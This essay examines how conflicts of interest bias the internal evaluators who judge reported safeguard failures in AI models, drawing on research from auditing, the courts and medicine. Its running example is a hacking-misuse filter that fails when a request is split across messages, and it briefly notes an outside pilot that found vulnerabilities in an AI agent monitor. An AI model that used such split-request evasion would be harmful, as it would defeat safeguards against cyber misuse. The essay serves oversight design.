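Suppose that an invented company is about to release a model called M. An outside researcher reports that M's cyber-misuse filter, which blocks requests for help with hacking, fails when she splits a request over several messages. The company has eight evaluators, and all of them own shares. Their other ties are these:

| Evaluator | Likely pull on this claim | How the company could find out |
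|---|---|---|
| Two who built the filter | Towards calling split messages outside its purpose | Code history |
| One who tuned it eight months ago | Towards defending the threshold she set | Log of settings, if the search goes back far enough |
| One married to the product lead | Towards protecting the launch and the household's income | Probably only by asking |
| One who reports to the launch owner | Towards a milder rating | Organisation chart |
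| One who wrote the disputed test, which used only single messages | Towards defending the test's result | Name on the test file |
| Two with no tie but shares | Weakly towards an on-time launch | Share records, which list all eight |

Six of the eight have a tie that gives them a personal reason to doubt the claim, so if the company assigned it at random, there would be a three-in-four chance that it went to one of them. A vote of all eight would not solve this problem, because the six ties bias people in the same direction.

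The six may not all need to step aside, since a change of settings eight months ago may matter less than a marriage. But even if the company removed all six, the two who remained would still own shares. Giving the claim to one of them would remove the influence of a builder's pride and a spouse's loyalty, but that person would still gain when M sells.

The company could find five of the six ties in its own records without anyone's cooperation. It cannot use those records to confirm that the last two evaluators have no ties, because a conversation about a new job leaves no trace in the code history, so it has to ask them too.

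### What to ask on the disclosure form

A form that asks "Do you have a conflict of interest?" will miss many of these ties, because the filter's builders may sincerely believe that they can be fair and answer no. Questions about facts don't depend on evaluators' opinions of their own fairness.

The company should first fill in the names of the model, the safeguard, the disputed test, the product lead, the launch owner and, where it can, the person making the claim. An evaluator cannot declare a tie to someone she doesn't know is involved. She would then answer questions such as these:

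1. Have you ever designed, written, trained, tuned, reviewed or approved any part of this model or safeguard? What did you do, and when did you last do it?
2. Did you write or choose the disputed test, or set its pass mark?
3. Who sets your pay and writes your appraisal? Does that person, or anyone above them, answer for the launch date?
4. Does any payment to you, or to someone in your household, depend on this release?
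5. Do you have a family, romantic or household tie to anyone on the product team, to the launch owner or to the person making the claim?
6. Have you applied for, discussed or accepted a job on the product team?
7. Have you said in public, or signed internally, anything about whether this safeguard works?
8. Have you competed with the product team, or with the person making the claim, for a role, a budget or a choice of design? Has there been a formal complaint in either direction?
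9. What shares or options do you hold in this company, and when do you next expect to sell any? Do you hold any in another AI developer?

The evaluator who tuned the filter could truthfully answer no if the first question asked only whether she had "built" it, or asked only about the past six months. Asking for a date lets the company decide later how much an old tie should count.

All eight evaluators own shares, so it is more useful to ask about amounts, sale dates and holdings in rivals when choosing between them. The company already has most of its own share records and could fill in that part itself, along with anything it finds in the code history. The evaluator would then only need to correct the entries, and the code history should show approvals she has forgotten.

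Job hopes, relationships and old quarrels are much harder to check, and people will be less candid about them if their answers circulate. The product lead in particular should not see the forms, because an evaluator who wants to join the product team might not disclose it.

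## How far such ties bias judgement

Six of the eight evaluators in the last example had a tie that might bias them. How much this should worry the company depends on how strongly each kind of tie sways people. The best measurements come from accounting, the courts, pollution control and medicine. Most of them concern outsiders judging a client's affairs, but an internal evaluator is a salaried employee judging a technical claim, so some results apply to her better than others.

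### Loyalty to a side

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who have taken a side can be impartial when asked for their honest opinion. In one experiment they put 112 paid volunteers, with an average age of 24, into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same material about a company for sale. The advisers reviewed their own client's estimate of the company's value, recommended a price, and then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were asked to be as impartial as possible in this valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had settled on.

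On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers apparently believed what they had been arguing, since their clients would not see these figures and favouring the client could only cost them the bonus.

The researchers also varied the advisers' pay. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gain, and some a small fee plus up to $10 that the client could award afterwards as "future business". The pay scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations, and advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients too. The hope of future business is the nearest equivalent to an evaluator's hope of a job on the product team, and it did change what advisers told their clients. Only 17% of advisers hoping for future business endorsed the client's estimate outright, against about half of the others,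 but two-thirds of the changes they suggested pushed the client's case further. They may have been trying to look useful.

In another experiment, with 112 people, the researchers paid every adviser a flat $9 and varied how well the advisers knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged papers, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. The private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million for sellers' advisers and $11.3 million for buyers' advisers, and closeness made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their client leaned towards the client's side by $1.4 million on average, against $3.5 million for the rest, but a gap of that size could be chance in so small a sample.

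Money and friendship may still bias judgement. Each experiment spread 56 advisers over six combinations of side and condition, or about nine people in each, so only a large effect was likely to show. The stakes were also small, a few dollars and a short chat, whereas an evaluator at an AI company may own shares worth millions and may have shared an office for years with the person who built a filter. The experiments do show that people can come to share a side's view when they gain nothing by it.

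Moore and colleagues think that once people have argued a case, its arguments come to mind more easily than the arguments against it. They suggest that pay mattered so little because people who are paid to argue can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people without that excuse may change their beliefs to fit what they said. If so, a bonus might distort an evaluator's private opinion less than loyalty does. But the researchers had predicted that money would increase the bias, and they offered this explanation after finding that it didn't.

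They also gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five invented cases that accounting rules did not settle. Nine later asked to withdraw their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for a potential investor in it. Those in the auditor's role approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Experience made no difference. A gap of eight percentage points is modest, but an imaginary employer is also a weak influence, and these auditors had reasons to be strict. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

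These results apply most directly to an evaluator who advises a product team and later judges its work. If she spends October helping the team argue that a filter is good enough to launch, and in November receives a claim that the filter fails, she is in much the same position as the sellers' advisers. The comparison is weaker for plain factual questions, such as whether a request got through, which anyone can see, than for judgements such as how many attempts to make and how much harm could follow.

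### Experts who think they work for one side

Courts have a similar problem, because each side in a case can hire its own expert. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, deceiving some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts were experienced and recently trained. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experts a two-day workshop in exchange for doing the paid consultation.

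Each expert scored the offenders on two standard instruments for predicting further crime. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, so the average expert on the prosecution's side scored an offender as more dangerous than roughly 80% of the defence's experts did. *Predicting Sexual Crime*, another article from the association, notes that the bias was much larger on the instrument that asks a clinician to rate psychopathic traits, which is more subjective and less standardised than the other.

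An evaluator's work involves both counting and judgement. Counting how many of sixty attempts got past a filter leaves little room for loyalty to bias the result, but rating the severity of the four that did leaves a lot. A company that can't replace a conflicted evaluator entirely might therefore get most of the benefit by having someone else rate severity, as long as the conflicted evaluator didn't also choose which attempts to make.

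Murrie's experts had never met the offenders and had not designed the instruments, so their bias came from the side they thought they were on. Payment may have contributed, since that side also seemed to be paying them, and the experiment does not separate the two. The largest effect was 0.85. The experiment's main advantage is that the researchers chose which side each expert worked for. Records from real cases show a similar pattern. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, describe earlier findings that the state's experts gave much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's in the same kind of proceeding. But a lawyer may pick an expert who already favours their side, and *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that such field studies can't explain where the bias comes from. A company's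 ticket records would have the same weakness. If the red team rates claims as more severe than the product team does, the reason may be that people who distrust models were more likely to join the red team.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in judging witness statements a summary of a child sexual abuse case. They told each participant that the defence, the accessory prosecution (which represents the alleged victim in German courts) or the court had requested their opinion. Ratings of the statement's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the statement than those working for the accessory prosecution did.

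Half of the participants also used a structured method that sets each piece of evidence against every competing explanation in a grid. It made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence. Other researchers whose work Otzipka and Volbert review had little success with milder remedies, such as asking people to consider both sides, and one of those teams could not reliably produce the bias with letters from the opposing parties. Otzipka and Volbert's sample fell short of the 206 people they had planned, and over half were students, so they could easily have missed a small benefit. Still, a company should not expect a checklist to correct for an evaluator's conflict of interest. It should read the evaluator's reasons as well as the rating, because a fair rating can come with a one-sided account of the evidence, and the next person to handle the case will rely on that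 account.

### Having made the thing oneself

The filter's builder has a stronger tie than any of these experts, since he is judging his own work. Psychologists who design a test and then publish studies of how well it performs are in a very similar position. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compares studies of three instruments for predicting whether offenders will commit new crimes. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), scores correlated with later offending at 0.37 in studies by the instruments' own authors and 0.28 in independent studies. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in reoffending that the instruments account for, about 14% in their authors' studies and 8% in the independent ones.

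That is a large difference, but bias may not explain all of it. The authors probably know best how to score their own instrument, and so might get better predictions from it. The same doubt arises when a builder reports that his filter blocks more attacks than his colleagues found. He may be lenient, or he may have set it up correctly when they did not. Comparing the two results won't show which is true, but it might become clear if he writes down his set-up and somebody else repeats the test.

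The comparison also draws on published research, where researchers have time, reviewers and a reputation to protect. A builder who closes a ticket has fewer outside constraints, but he has to explain one reported failure, while researchers who developed an instrument can choose among many studies and samples. The size of the effect in psychology is therefore a poor guide to its size in a company, although the direction is probably the same.

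### Who pays the auditor

Money had little effect in the laboratory, but changing how auditors got work and were paid had a very large effect in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measures emissions on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. In about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

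1. The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

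The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than it would usually cost to collect and analyse the samples. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the same engineers to some of these plants too. The engineers found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported roughly 85%. The auditors reported 37% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 10% for the engineers.

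Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to find out. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

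The experiment made the four changes together, and its sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the second-year bonuses helped on their own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings would do little, for example, if an auditor still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

Much of the misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate. If a plant paid less than the cost of taking the samples, the auditor may never have taken them. An engineer who gives up on a reported failure after ten attempts is usually making an honest error, and it is less clear that a bonus for accuracy would correct that. Duflo and colleagues, though, saw their trial as a test of a theory that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In Gujarat, at least, better incentives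 overcame most of whatever bias such ties had caused.

An AI company could copy the random assignment and the repeat readings fairly easily. The central fund is harder to copy, because any fund the company sets up would still hold the company's money. Paying evaluators from a budget that no product manager controls would remove the product team's influence over their pay, but evaluators who own shares in the company would still have a financial interest in the launch.

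Credit rating agencies offer a closer comparison with salaried staff. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of one agency where a business-oriented ratings team and a surveillance team assessed the same collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of debt. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company and presumably shared its interest in profitable ratings, so distance from the business side seems to have helped even inside one firm. However, the teams may also have differed in skill or information, and analysts were not assigned to them at random.

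### Second opinions in clinical trials

Evidence from medicine seems at first to suggest that such ties don't bias judgement. Large clinical trials often use a central committee of experts to decide whether each patient had, for example, a stroke, because the staff at each hospital may hope that the treatment works. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* pools 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which hospital staff and a committee judged the same kind of event. The reviewers divided the treatment's effect according to hospital staff by its effect according to the committee, so a ratio below 1 means that hospital staff made the new treatment look better. The average ratio was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04), so the committees seem to have made no difference overall.

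In 35 of these trials, however, the hospital staff did not know which treatment a patient had received. A doctor who badly wants a drug to succeed can't favour it without knowing who took it. The trials in which staff did know are few, and their results depend on how cases reached the committee:

| Did hospital staff know the treatment? | How cases reached the committee | Trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
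|---|---|---|---|
| No | Various ways | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Yes | Somebody identified them independently of hospital staff | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Yes | Hospital staff identified them | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

Two trials are far too few to establish a bias, and every interval in the table includes 1. But the three groups differ from each other by more than chance would easily explain, and the pattern makes sense, because a committee can correct wrong decisions only on the cases that hospital staff pass on to it. A company panel reviewing disputed failure claims would likewise miss wrongly closed tickets if it saw only the ones that conflicted evaluators had left open.

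Other reviews concentrate on assessors who knew which treatment patients received, and most find some bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled 83 trials in which both assessors who knew the treatment and assessors who did not judged outcomes. The treatment looked about 14% better on the odds scale when assessors knew it (a ratio of 0.86). They had moderate confidence in this result, which is more convincing than comparisons between different trials because those trials may differ in many other ways. One comparison between trials found no bias after adjusting for another feature of trial design, but its estimate was very uncertain.

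The effect also depends on the kind of outcome. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no effect when studies mix objective and subjective outcomes, but a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. This fits Murrie's finding that experts showed more bias on the more subjective instrument.

Trials of cancer drugs provide a milder example. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) examined trials where everyone knew who was getting which drug. Local doctors judged the new drugs slightly more favourably than central reviewers did on delaying the disease's progress (a ratio of 0.95), but not on how often tumours shrank. When both groups had judged the delay, only 62% of the published reports gave both sets of results, and the missing results may be those where the two disagreed most. Funada and colleagues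 sent 121 emails asking for the data and received 15 replies, one of which contained what they needed.

Average results can hide a lot of disagreement about individuals. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) reviews a trial in which local doctors and central experts agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. In other trials, they agreed about 90% of the time on whether a patient had had a stroke. None of the stroke trials reviewed would have reached a different result without a central committee. In a more recent trial, reported in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, local and central raters disagreed about 25.8% of patients' disability scores, but the estimated effects were similar whichever scores were used.

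A trial can tolerate such disagreement because errors in both directions roughly cancel over thousands of patients. A company deciding whether to delay a launch is judging a single claim, so its errors have no chance to cancel. For an AI company, the disagreement over individual cases is therefore more informative than the average of 1.00. If competent people differ on a quarter of cases with no strong reason to favour either answer, a second evaluator is useful even when the first has no tie, though the second may be the one who is wrong.

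Errors that all go the same way do much more damage. Godolphin and colleagues simulated a bias in five stroke trials and found that misjudging about 2% to 6% of patients in one treatment's favour was enough to change the result. They stress that nobody has found such a bias in a real stroke trial. Committees cost an average of £2,295 for each outcome they corrected, which may be poor value in a trial where staff can't tell who received the drug.

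For part of the work, a company can reduce bias by hiding details that a reviewer doesn't need. A reviewer can judge how harmful a model's answer is without knowing which filter let it through or which team wants to launch. The people who built the filter would probably recognise it from the transcript, so this works better for colleagues with weaker ties.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

Letting people declare a tie and then carry on judging relies on someone correcting for the bias, and Moore and colleagues' advisers were bad at correcting for their own. They knew that their role had influenced them, and the average adviser in the pay experiment rated the bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But they greatly underestimated its size. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their private valuations by about $130,000, when those valuations were on average $4.2 million below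 the professors'. A manager who corrected for the advisers' own estimate of their bias would have closed about 3% of the gap.

Advisers in the experiment on personal relationships were also too confident. Of these advisers, 57% bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) treats this lack of awareness as the central problem. Its theory of moral seduction is meant to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. This is another reason for a disclosure form to ask only for facts, and for somebody else to estimate how much they matter.

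When an evaluator discloses that he built the filter he is judging, his manager learns which way he may lean, but not how far. She may allow too little for this bias, or even trust him more for being frank. The evaluator, having declared the tie, may also relax and leave the correcting to her, which would make his advice worse. Cain, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on disclosure under Moore and George Loewenstein, emphasises disclosure's "many shortcomings" and asks which organisational settings might reduce or aggravate them.

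A company is probably one of the better settings for disclosure. A patient who learns that her doctor has shares in a drug maker may have no other doctor to ask, but a manager who learns that an evaluator built the filter being tested can give the ticket to someone else or order a second test. Disclosure is useful when it leads to a step like that. If the evaluator declares the conflict and then closes the ticket anyway, the company has a record of the conflict, but the judgement is just as biased. This is partly an inference, because Moore's experiments measured how well people understood their own bias, not how managers respond to a declaration.

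### When insiders and outsiders judge the same model

There is much less direct evidence from AI companies. The nearest case is the 2026 disagreement over automated research, in which METR was more inclined than Anthropic to think that particular models had crossed a threshold. The insiders took the more reassuring view, as bias would predict. But the two organisations were applying different thresholds, partly to different models, and an honest difference of opinion would look the same as bias.

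Measuring bias by comparing an insider's answer with an outsider's requires a third answer to check both against. Duflo and colleagues had the engineers' readings, and Moore and colleagues had the professors' valuation, which was itself only an expert estimate. Nobody has a similar benchmark for whether AI is speeding up AI research. A disputed claim that the filter failed is easier to check, because someone with no tie to the filter can send the same split messages to the same version of it, much as the engineers in Gujarat went back to the same chimneys.

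## Choosing between automatic and case-by-case disqualification

Someone has to send those split messages to the filter again, decide when enough attempts have failed, and rate the harm if some succeed. A company can decide in advance who may not do this work (an automatic rule), or wait for a claim and then weigh each person's ties (a case-by-case rule). Courts, internal auditors and banks combine the two in different proportions.

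### The case for a fixed list

Under an automatic rule, people know who is disqualified before anyone reports a failure. If working on a filter bars an evaluator from judging it for a year, the head of the red team can see in March that only two of her staff could judge a claim against it in June, and she has time to train a third. Under a case-by-case rule, she may learn how few are eligible only when the claim arrives, nine days before launch.

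A list also makes removal less personal, because telling a colleague to hand over a ticket when his name is in the code history is a clerical matter. Telling him to do so because he might not be fair is close to an accusation, and in a team of eight most people would rather keep quiet. A rule that works only when somebody voices a doubt will probably miss the cases where doing so is most awkward, such as when the doubt is about a well-liked senior engineer.

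A list of disqualifying ties also doesn't depend on the conflicted person's view of his own fairness. The advisers Moore and colleagues studied badly underestimated their own bias, so an evaluator's assurance that he can be fair is weak evidence. A manager may judge his tie better than he does, but she may be working towards the same launch date, and the more factors she is free to weigh, the more that date can influence her decision.

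Compliance with an automatic rule is also easy to check afterwards. An auditor can compare the code history with the ticket log and count how many claims a filter's builders closed. Under a case-by-case rule, she would have to assess a file of plausible reasons for letting them stay, which is harder.

The usual objection that people without ties don't know enough to judge may be less true than insiders think. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was a single pilot with no comparison group, and Anthropic's own staff might have found the same vulnerabilities if they had been given three free weeks. But a competent outsider with good access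 can evidently learn a system fast enough to be useful.

### The case for weighing each tie

Automatic disqualification removes scarce knowledge along with bias. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, even among outside evaluators, who come from a much larger pool than one company's red team.

Lists can also disqualify people with trivial ties and miss people with serious ones. A rule based on code history would treat someone who corrected a spelling mistake in a filter's error message the same as the person who designed the filter. A rule that disqualifies the product lead's husband would clear her ex-husband, who may have stronger feelings about her launch. No drafter will think of every such case, and an evaluator whose situation isn't on the list may sincerely conclude that she has no conflict.

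Automatic rules can be gamed. A product lead who dreads a strict evaluator can ask her to help with the filter for an afternoon, and a rule with a 12-month look-back period then disqualifies her from judging it for a year. A company can also avoid a disqualification by moving an evaluator to a different manager on paper a week before the claim reaches her. Someone who looked at the circumstances would disregard both moves. The product lead can try to persuade whoever decides case by case, but he has to do so each time, and somebody may remember the conversation.

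### What American judges must do

Section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Disqualification of justice, judge, or magistrate judge*, combines the two approaches for federal judges in the United States. Under the general test in subsection (a), a judge must step aside from any case in which his "impartiality might reasonably be questioned". Subsection (b) lists circumstances in which he must step aside regardless. They include having worked as a lawyer on the same matter, having given an opinion on its merits while in government service, owning a financial interest in one of the parties, and having a relative as close as a niece or uncle who is a party or a lawyer in the case.

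Congress gave the section this form in 1974. The previous version mainly disqualified judges who had a "substantial interest" in a case, and left each judge to decide what was substantial. A Justice Department letter from that year (Ford Library, 1974) describes the bill as a way to enhance public confidence in the courts. The new text defined a financial interest as ownership "however small", so a judge who owns a single share in a company can't hear its case.

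This strict rule has exceptions. A judge who owns part of a mutual fund does not count as owning the shares it holds unless he helps to manage the fund. A judge who holds a policy with a mutual insurance company is a part-owner of the company, but that interest counts only if the case could substantially affect its value. Under an exception Congress added in 1988, a judge who has put substantial time into a case when a financial interest comes to light may sell it and stay on the case, unless the outcome could have substantially affected the interest.

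The statute also lets the parties agree to keep a judge whose conflict falls only under the general test, once he has disclosed it fully on the record, but not a judge with a listed tie.

An AI company could borrow much of this, but three parts fit badly. The first is the financial rule, which, read literally, would remove all eight evaluators in the earlier example. The rule works for courts because they can usually find another judge who owns no stock in the party. The exception for mutual insurance suggests a workable substitute, in which an evaluator's ordinary shares count only when the claim could noticeably move the share price. Few failure claims could do that, though a finding that a model had crossed a major danger threshold might.

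Court rules also disqualify judges who have personal knowledge of the disputed facts. The parties supply the evidence and each side can challenge it, so a judge who brings in private knowledge disrupts that process. But an evaluator has to find the facts herself, and she needs private knowledge of how the filter scores a message.

Consent is also hard to apply to AI companies. The product lead would gladly accept the filter's builder as judge, and her consent would be no safeguard because the bias favours her. The outside researcher who made the claim has a reason to object, but even she can't consent on behalf of people whom an attacker might harm with the model's help. It would be safer for a company to copy only the prohibition, so that nobody can waive a listed tie.

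The general test also needs rewording. Judges step aside when outsiders could reasonably doubt their impartiality, but the Institute of Medicine's committee distrusted this kind of appearance test. A company can ask the narrower question of whether a colleague who knew the facts and had no stake would expect this tie to sway this evaluator on this claim.

### How long past work should count

An evaluator who built a filter can't remove that conflict of interest the way a judge can remove a financial one by selling shares. Only time can remedy it, so rules about past work need a look-back period.

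Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' 2024 standards, internal auditors must refrain from assessing specific activities for which they were previously responsible. An auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if she was responsible for the activity within the previous 12 months. The presumption applies to assurance work, in which the auditor gives others a conclusion they will rely on. If she is only advising, she may go ahead after disclosing her earlier responsibility to whoever asked for the advice.

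The IIA's rule is automatic in some cases and relies on case-by-case judgement in others. An auditor who ran a process within the past 12 months is presumed to be biased when assessing it, and nobody has to prove the bias. After 12 months the presumption lapses, but the auditor still has a general duty to avoid conflicts of interest. When an audit team has advised on something it must now assess, the head of audit must judge the particular case and confirm that the nature of the advice doesn't impair objectivity. If an impairment is unavoidable, the auditor must disclose it and the team must mitigate it.

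Treating advice leniently looks doubtful for AI evaluators, because Moore's advisers came to share their clients' view even though they hadn't made the thing they were valuing. Helping the product team argue that a filter is ready may give an evaluator as strong a stake in the filter as writing part of its code.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for national regulators, recommends a cooling-off period for auditors whom a bank recruits from its own staff. Under its *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), they should not audit activities for which they were responsible until a "sufficiently long" period has passed, but the committee gives no number. It took the same approach in guidance that it issued after the financial crisis and still lists as current (Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, 2012). Bahrain's central bank adopted nearly the same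 sentence in rule *HC-6.5.22* (2018), but changed "should" to "must" and set the period at one year. This is probably because the central bank has to decide whether a particular bank has broken a rule, while the committee advises regulators in many countries.

Basel's guidance also shows how look-back periods conflict with other good practices. It recommends moving auditors between areas, since long routine can dull their judgement, and allows banks to move staff between audit and other departments. Every move from a business department into audit then starts a cooling-off period. A red team that recruits from product teams has the same problem, because the recruits who know most about a new filter can't yet test it. Gomez and colleagues similarly warn that auditors at AI companies who come from technical or safety teams may lose their independence if they audit controls they recently helped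 design, unless clear cooling-off safeguards apply.

The twelve-month waiting period may be based on the audit cycle, though this is a guess. Companies typically audit their high-risk areas once a year, according to Gomez and colleagues, so an auditor who waits a year sits out roughly one round. If an AI company puts out a major release about every 110 days, a year covers three releases, and four months would be enough to sit out one.

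But elapsed time may be the wrong measure. Suppose an engineer designed a filter 14 months ago and the company still uses it. He has the same reason to defend it as he had on the day it shipped, while an engineer whose work the company replaced last month may no longer care much. A better rule would disqualify people for as long as their work remains in the system being judged, plus some months for loyalty to fade. This could exclude the designer of a long-lived filter for years, so a company could adopt the rule only if it had another way to use his knowledge.

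### Dividing the work instead of removing the person

Banks use statistical models to decide, for example, who gets a loan, and they employ validators to check them. For fifteen years the main American text on this was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). It said validation is generally done by people who did not develop the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. But it allowed that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, provided that an independent party critically reviews their work and carries out additional checks.

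The idea is useful because it separates running a test from deciding what the test shows. The filter's builder could suggest which ways of splitting a request are most likely to get through, and could even run them, while someone without a conflict of interest adds her own attempts and writes the conclusion. She must not simply sign his summary. If he chose all sixty attempts, her independence comes too late to matter, which is presumably why the guidance called for additional work as well as review.

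In April 2026 the agencies replaced this text. Banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old text, according to the law firm Orrick's note *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for "effective challenge" by experts independent enough to stay objective, and still mentions conflicts between the people who develop models and the people who validate them. But its section on validation drops both the arrangement for developers' work and the requirement for an independent reviewer. According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

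The revised guidance moves banks towards case-by-case judgement. It also has less force, since a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. They do not report that developers caught as many errors as independent validators, so the change isn't evidence that independence is unimportant. The guidance also doesn't cover AI companies' generative models, because the agencies considered generative AI too new and fast-moving.

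The agencies' advice on urgent business needs is still worth copying. When such a need forces a bank to use a model before validation is finished, they suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. An AI company with no suitable judge before launch day could likewise release the model to fewer customers, or hold back the disputed feature, until someone without a conflict of interest has reviewed it.

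### Eight evaluators under each rule

Suppose the company with the disputed cyber-misuse filter adopts a strict list. It removes anyone who built, tuned or tested the filter in the past 12 months, anyone with a family tie to the product team, and anyone who reports to the launch owner. Assume that the builders and the test's author finished their work within the year. A manager who weighs each tie might reach different answers:

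| Evaluator | Strict list, 12-month look-back | Case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Two who built the filter | Out | Probably out as judges, but useful for suggesting attacks |
| One who tuned it eight months ago | Out | Depends on whether her threshold is still in use and matters to the claim |
| One married to the product lead | Out | Out |
| One who reports to the launch owner | Out | Out, unless another manager can set her pay and appraisal |
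| One who wrote the disputed test | Out | Out for rating the claim, since it disputes the test |
| Two with no particular tie | In | In, if they know enough |

The strict list leaves two people eligible to judge. If one is on leave and other claims arrive that week, the other may stop after ten attempts for lack of time. The rule could then cause the careless ticket closures it was meant to prevent.

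The tuner's conflict of interest depends on why the filter misses split messages. Each part may score below the threshold she set, in which case a lower threshold might have caught them and she has a decision to defend. Or the filter may never look at the conversation as a whole, in which case no sensible threshold would have helped. Nobody knows which it is when the ticket arrives, so a manager could reasonably let her reproduce the failure and ask one of the evaluators without ties to rate it.

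Small changes in the dates produce odd results. If the builders finished the filter 14 months ago, both could return under the strict list, while the woman who changed one setting in the spring would still be excluded. With a six-month look-back, she could return as well. Dates don't affect the marriage or the reporting line in this way, because both are current.

### When a tied expert is worth keeping

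Whether to remove a judge with a conflict of interest depends on who would replace them. Suppose 30 of 100 claimed failures are real, and a less skilled judge with no conflict would miss 9 of them. An expert with a conflict should stay if he would miss 6, because replacing him would let three more real failures through, but he should go if the conflict makes him miss 12.

The share of valid claims a tied expert misses depends on both his skill and his bias. Suppose he would miss 15% without the tie, while a less skilled untied judge would miss 30%. If he misses 20% with the tie, his bias has added 5 percentage points and he is still the better judge. If he misses 40%, it has added 25 points and the untied judge is better. The tied expert is worth keeping as long as his bias adds fewer errors than his skill prevents.

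Judges also make the opposite mistake, by upholding claims that are false. A false alarm may delay a launch for nothing. Adding invented rates for the 70 invalid claims gives this picture:

| Judge | Valid claims missed, out of 30 | Invalid claims upheld, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Untied, less skilled | 9 | 14 |
| Tied expert, weak bias | 6 | 7 |
| Tied expert, strong bias | 12 | 7 |

The expert with a weak bias misses fewer failures and raises fewer false alarms than the untied judge. The expert with a strong bias misses three more failures than the untied judge but raises seven fewer false alarms, so he should stay only if a missed failure does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. The ratio is probably much higher for a filter that blocks help with hacking, so he should be disqualified from judging it, but he might stay for a filter that stops a model from being rude.

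The choice also depends on the proportion of claims that are valid. If only 10 of the 100 were valid and everyone's error rates stayed the same, the strongly biased expert would miss one more failure than the untied judge (4 against 3) but raise nine fewer false alarms (9 against 18). Removing him would then be justified only if a missed failure were more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. A company that receives many invalid claims therefore has more reason to keep its experts, even biased ones.

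### What the company cannot see

A real company would have almost none of these numbers. Suppose the expert upholds 18 of 100 claims, all correctly. He could have missed 40% of 30 valid claims or 10% of 20 valid claims. The company couldn't tell from the ticket log whether he was a badly biased judge facing many real failures or a good judge facing few.

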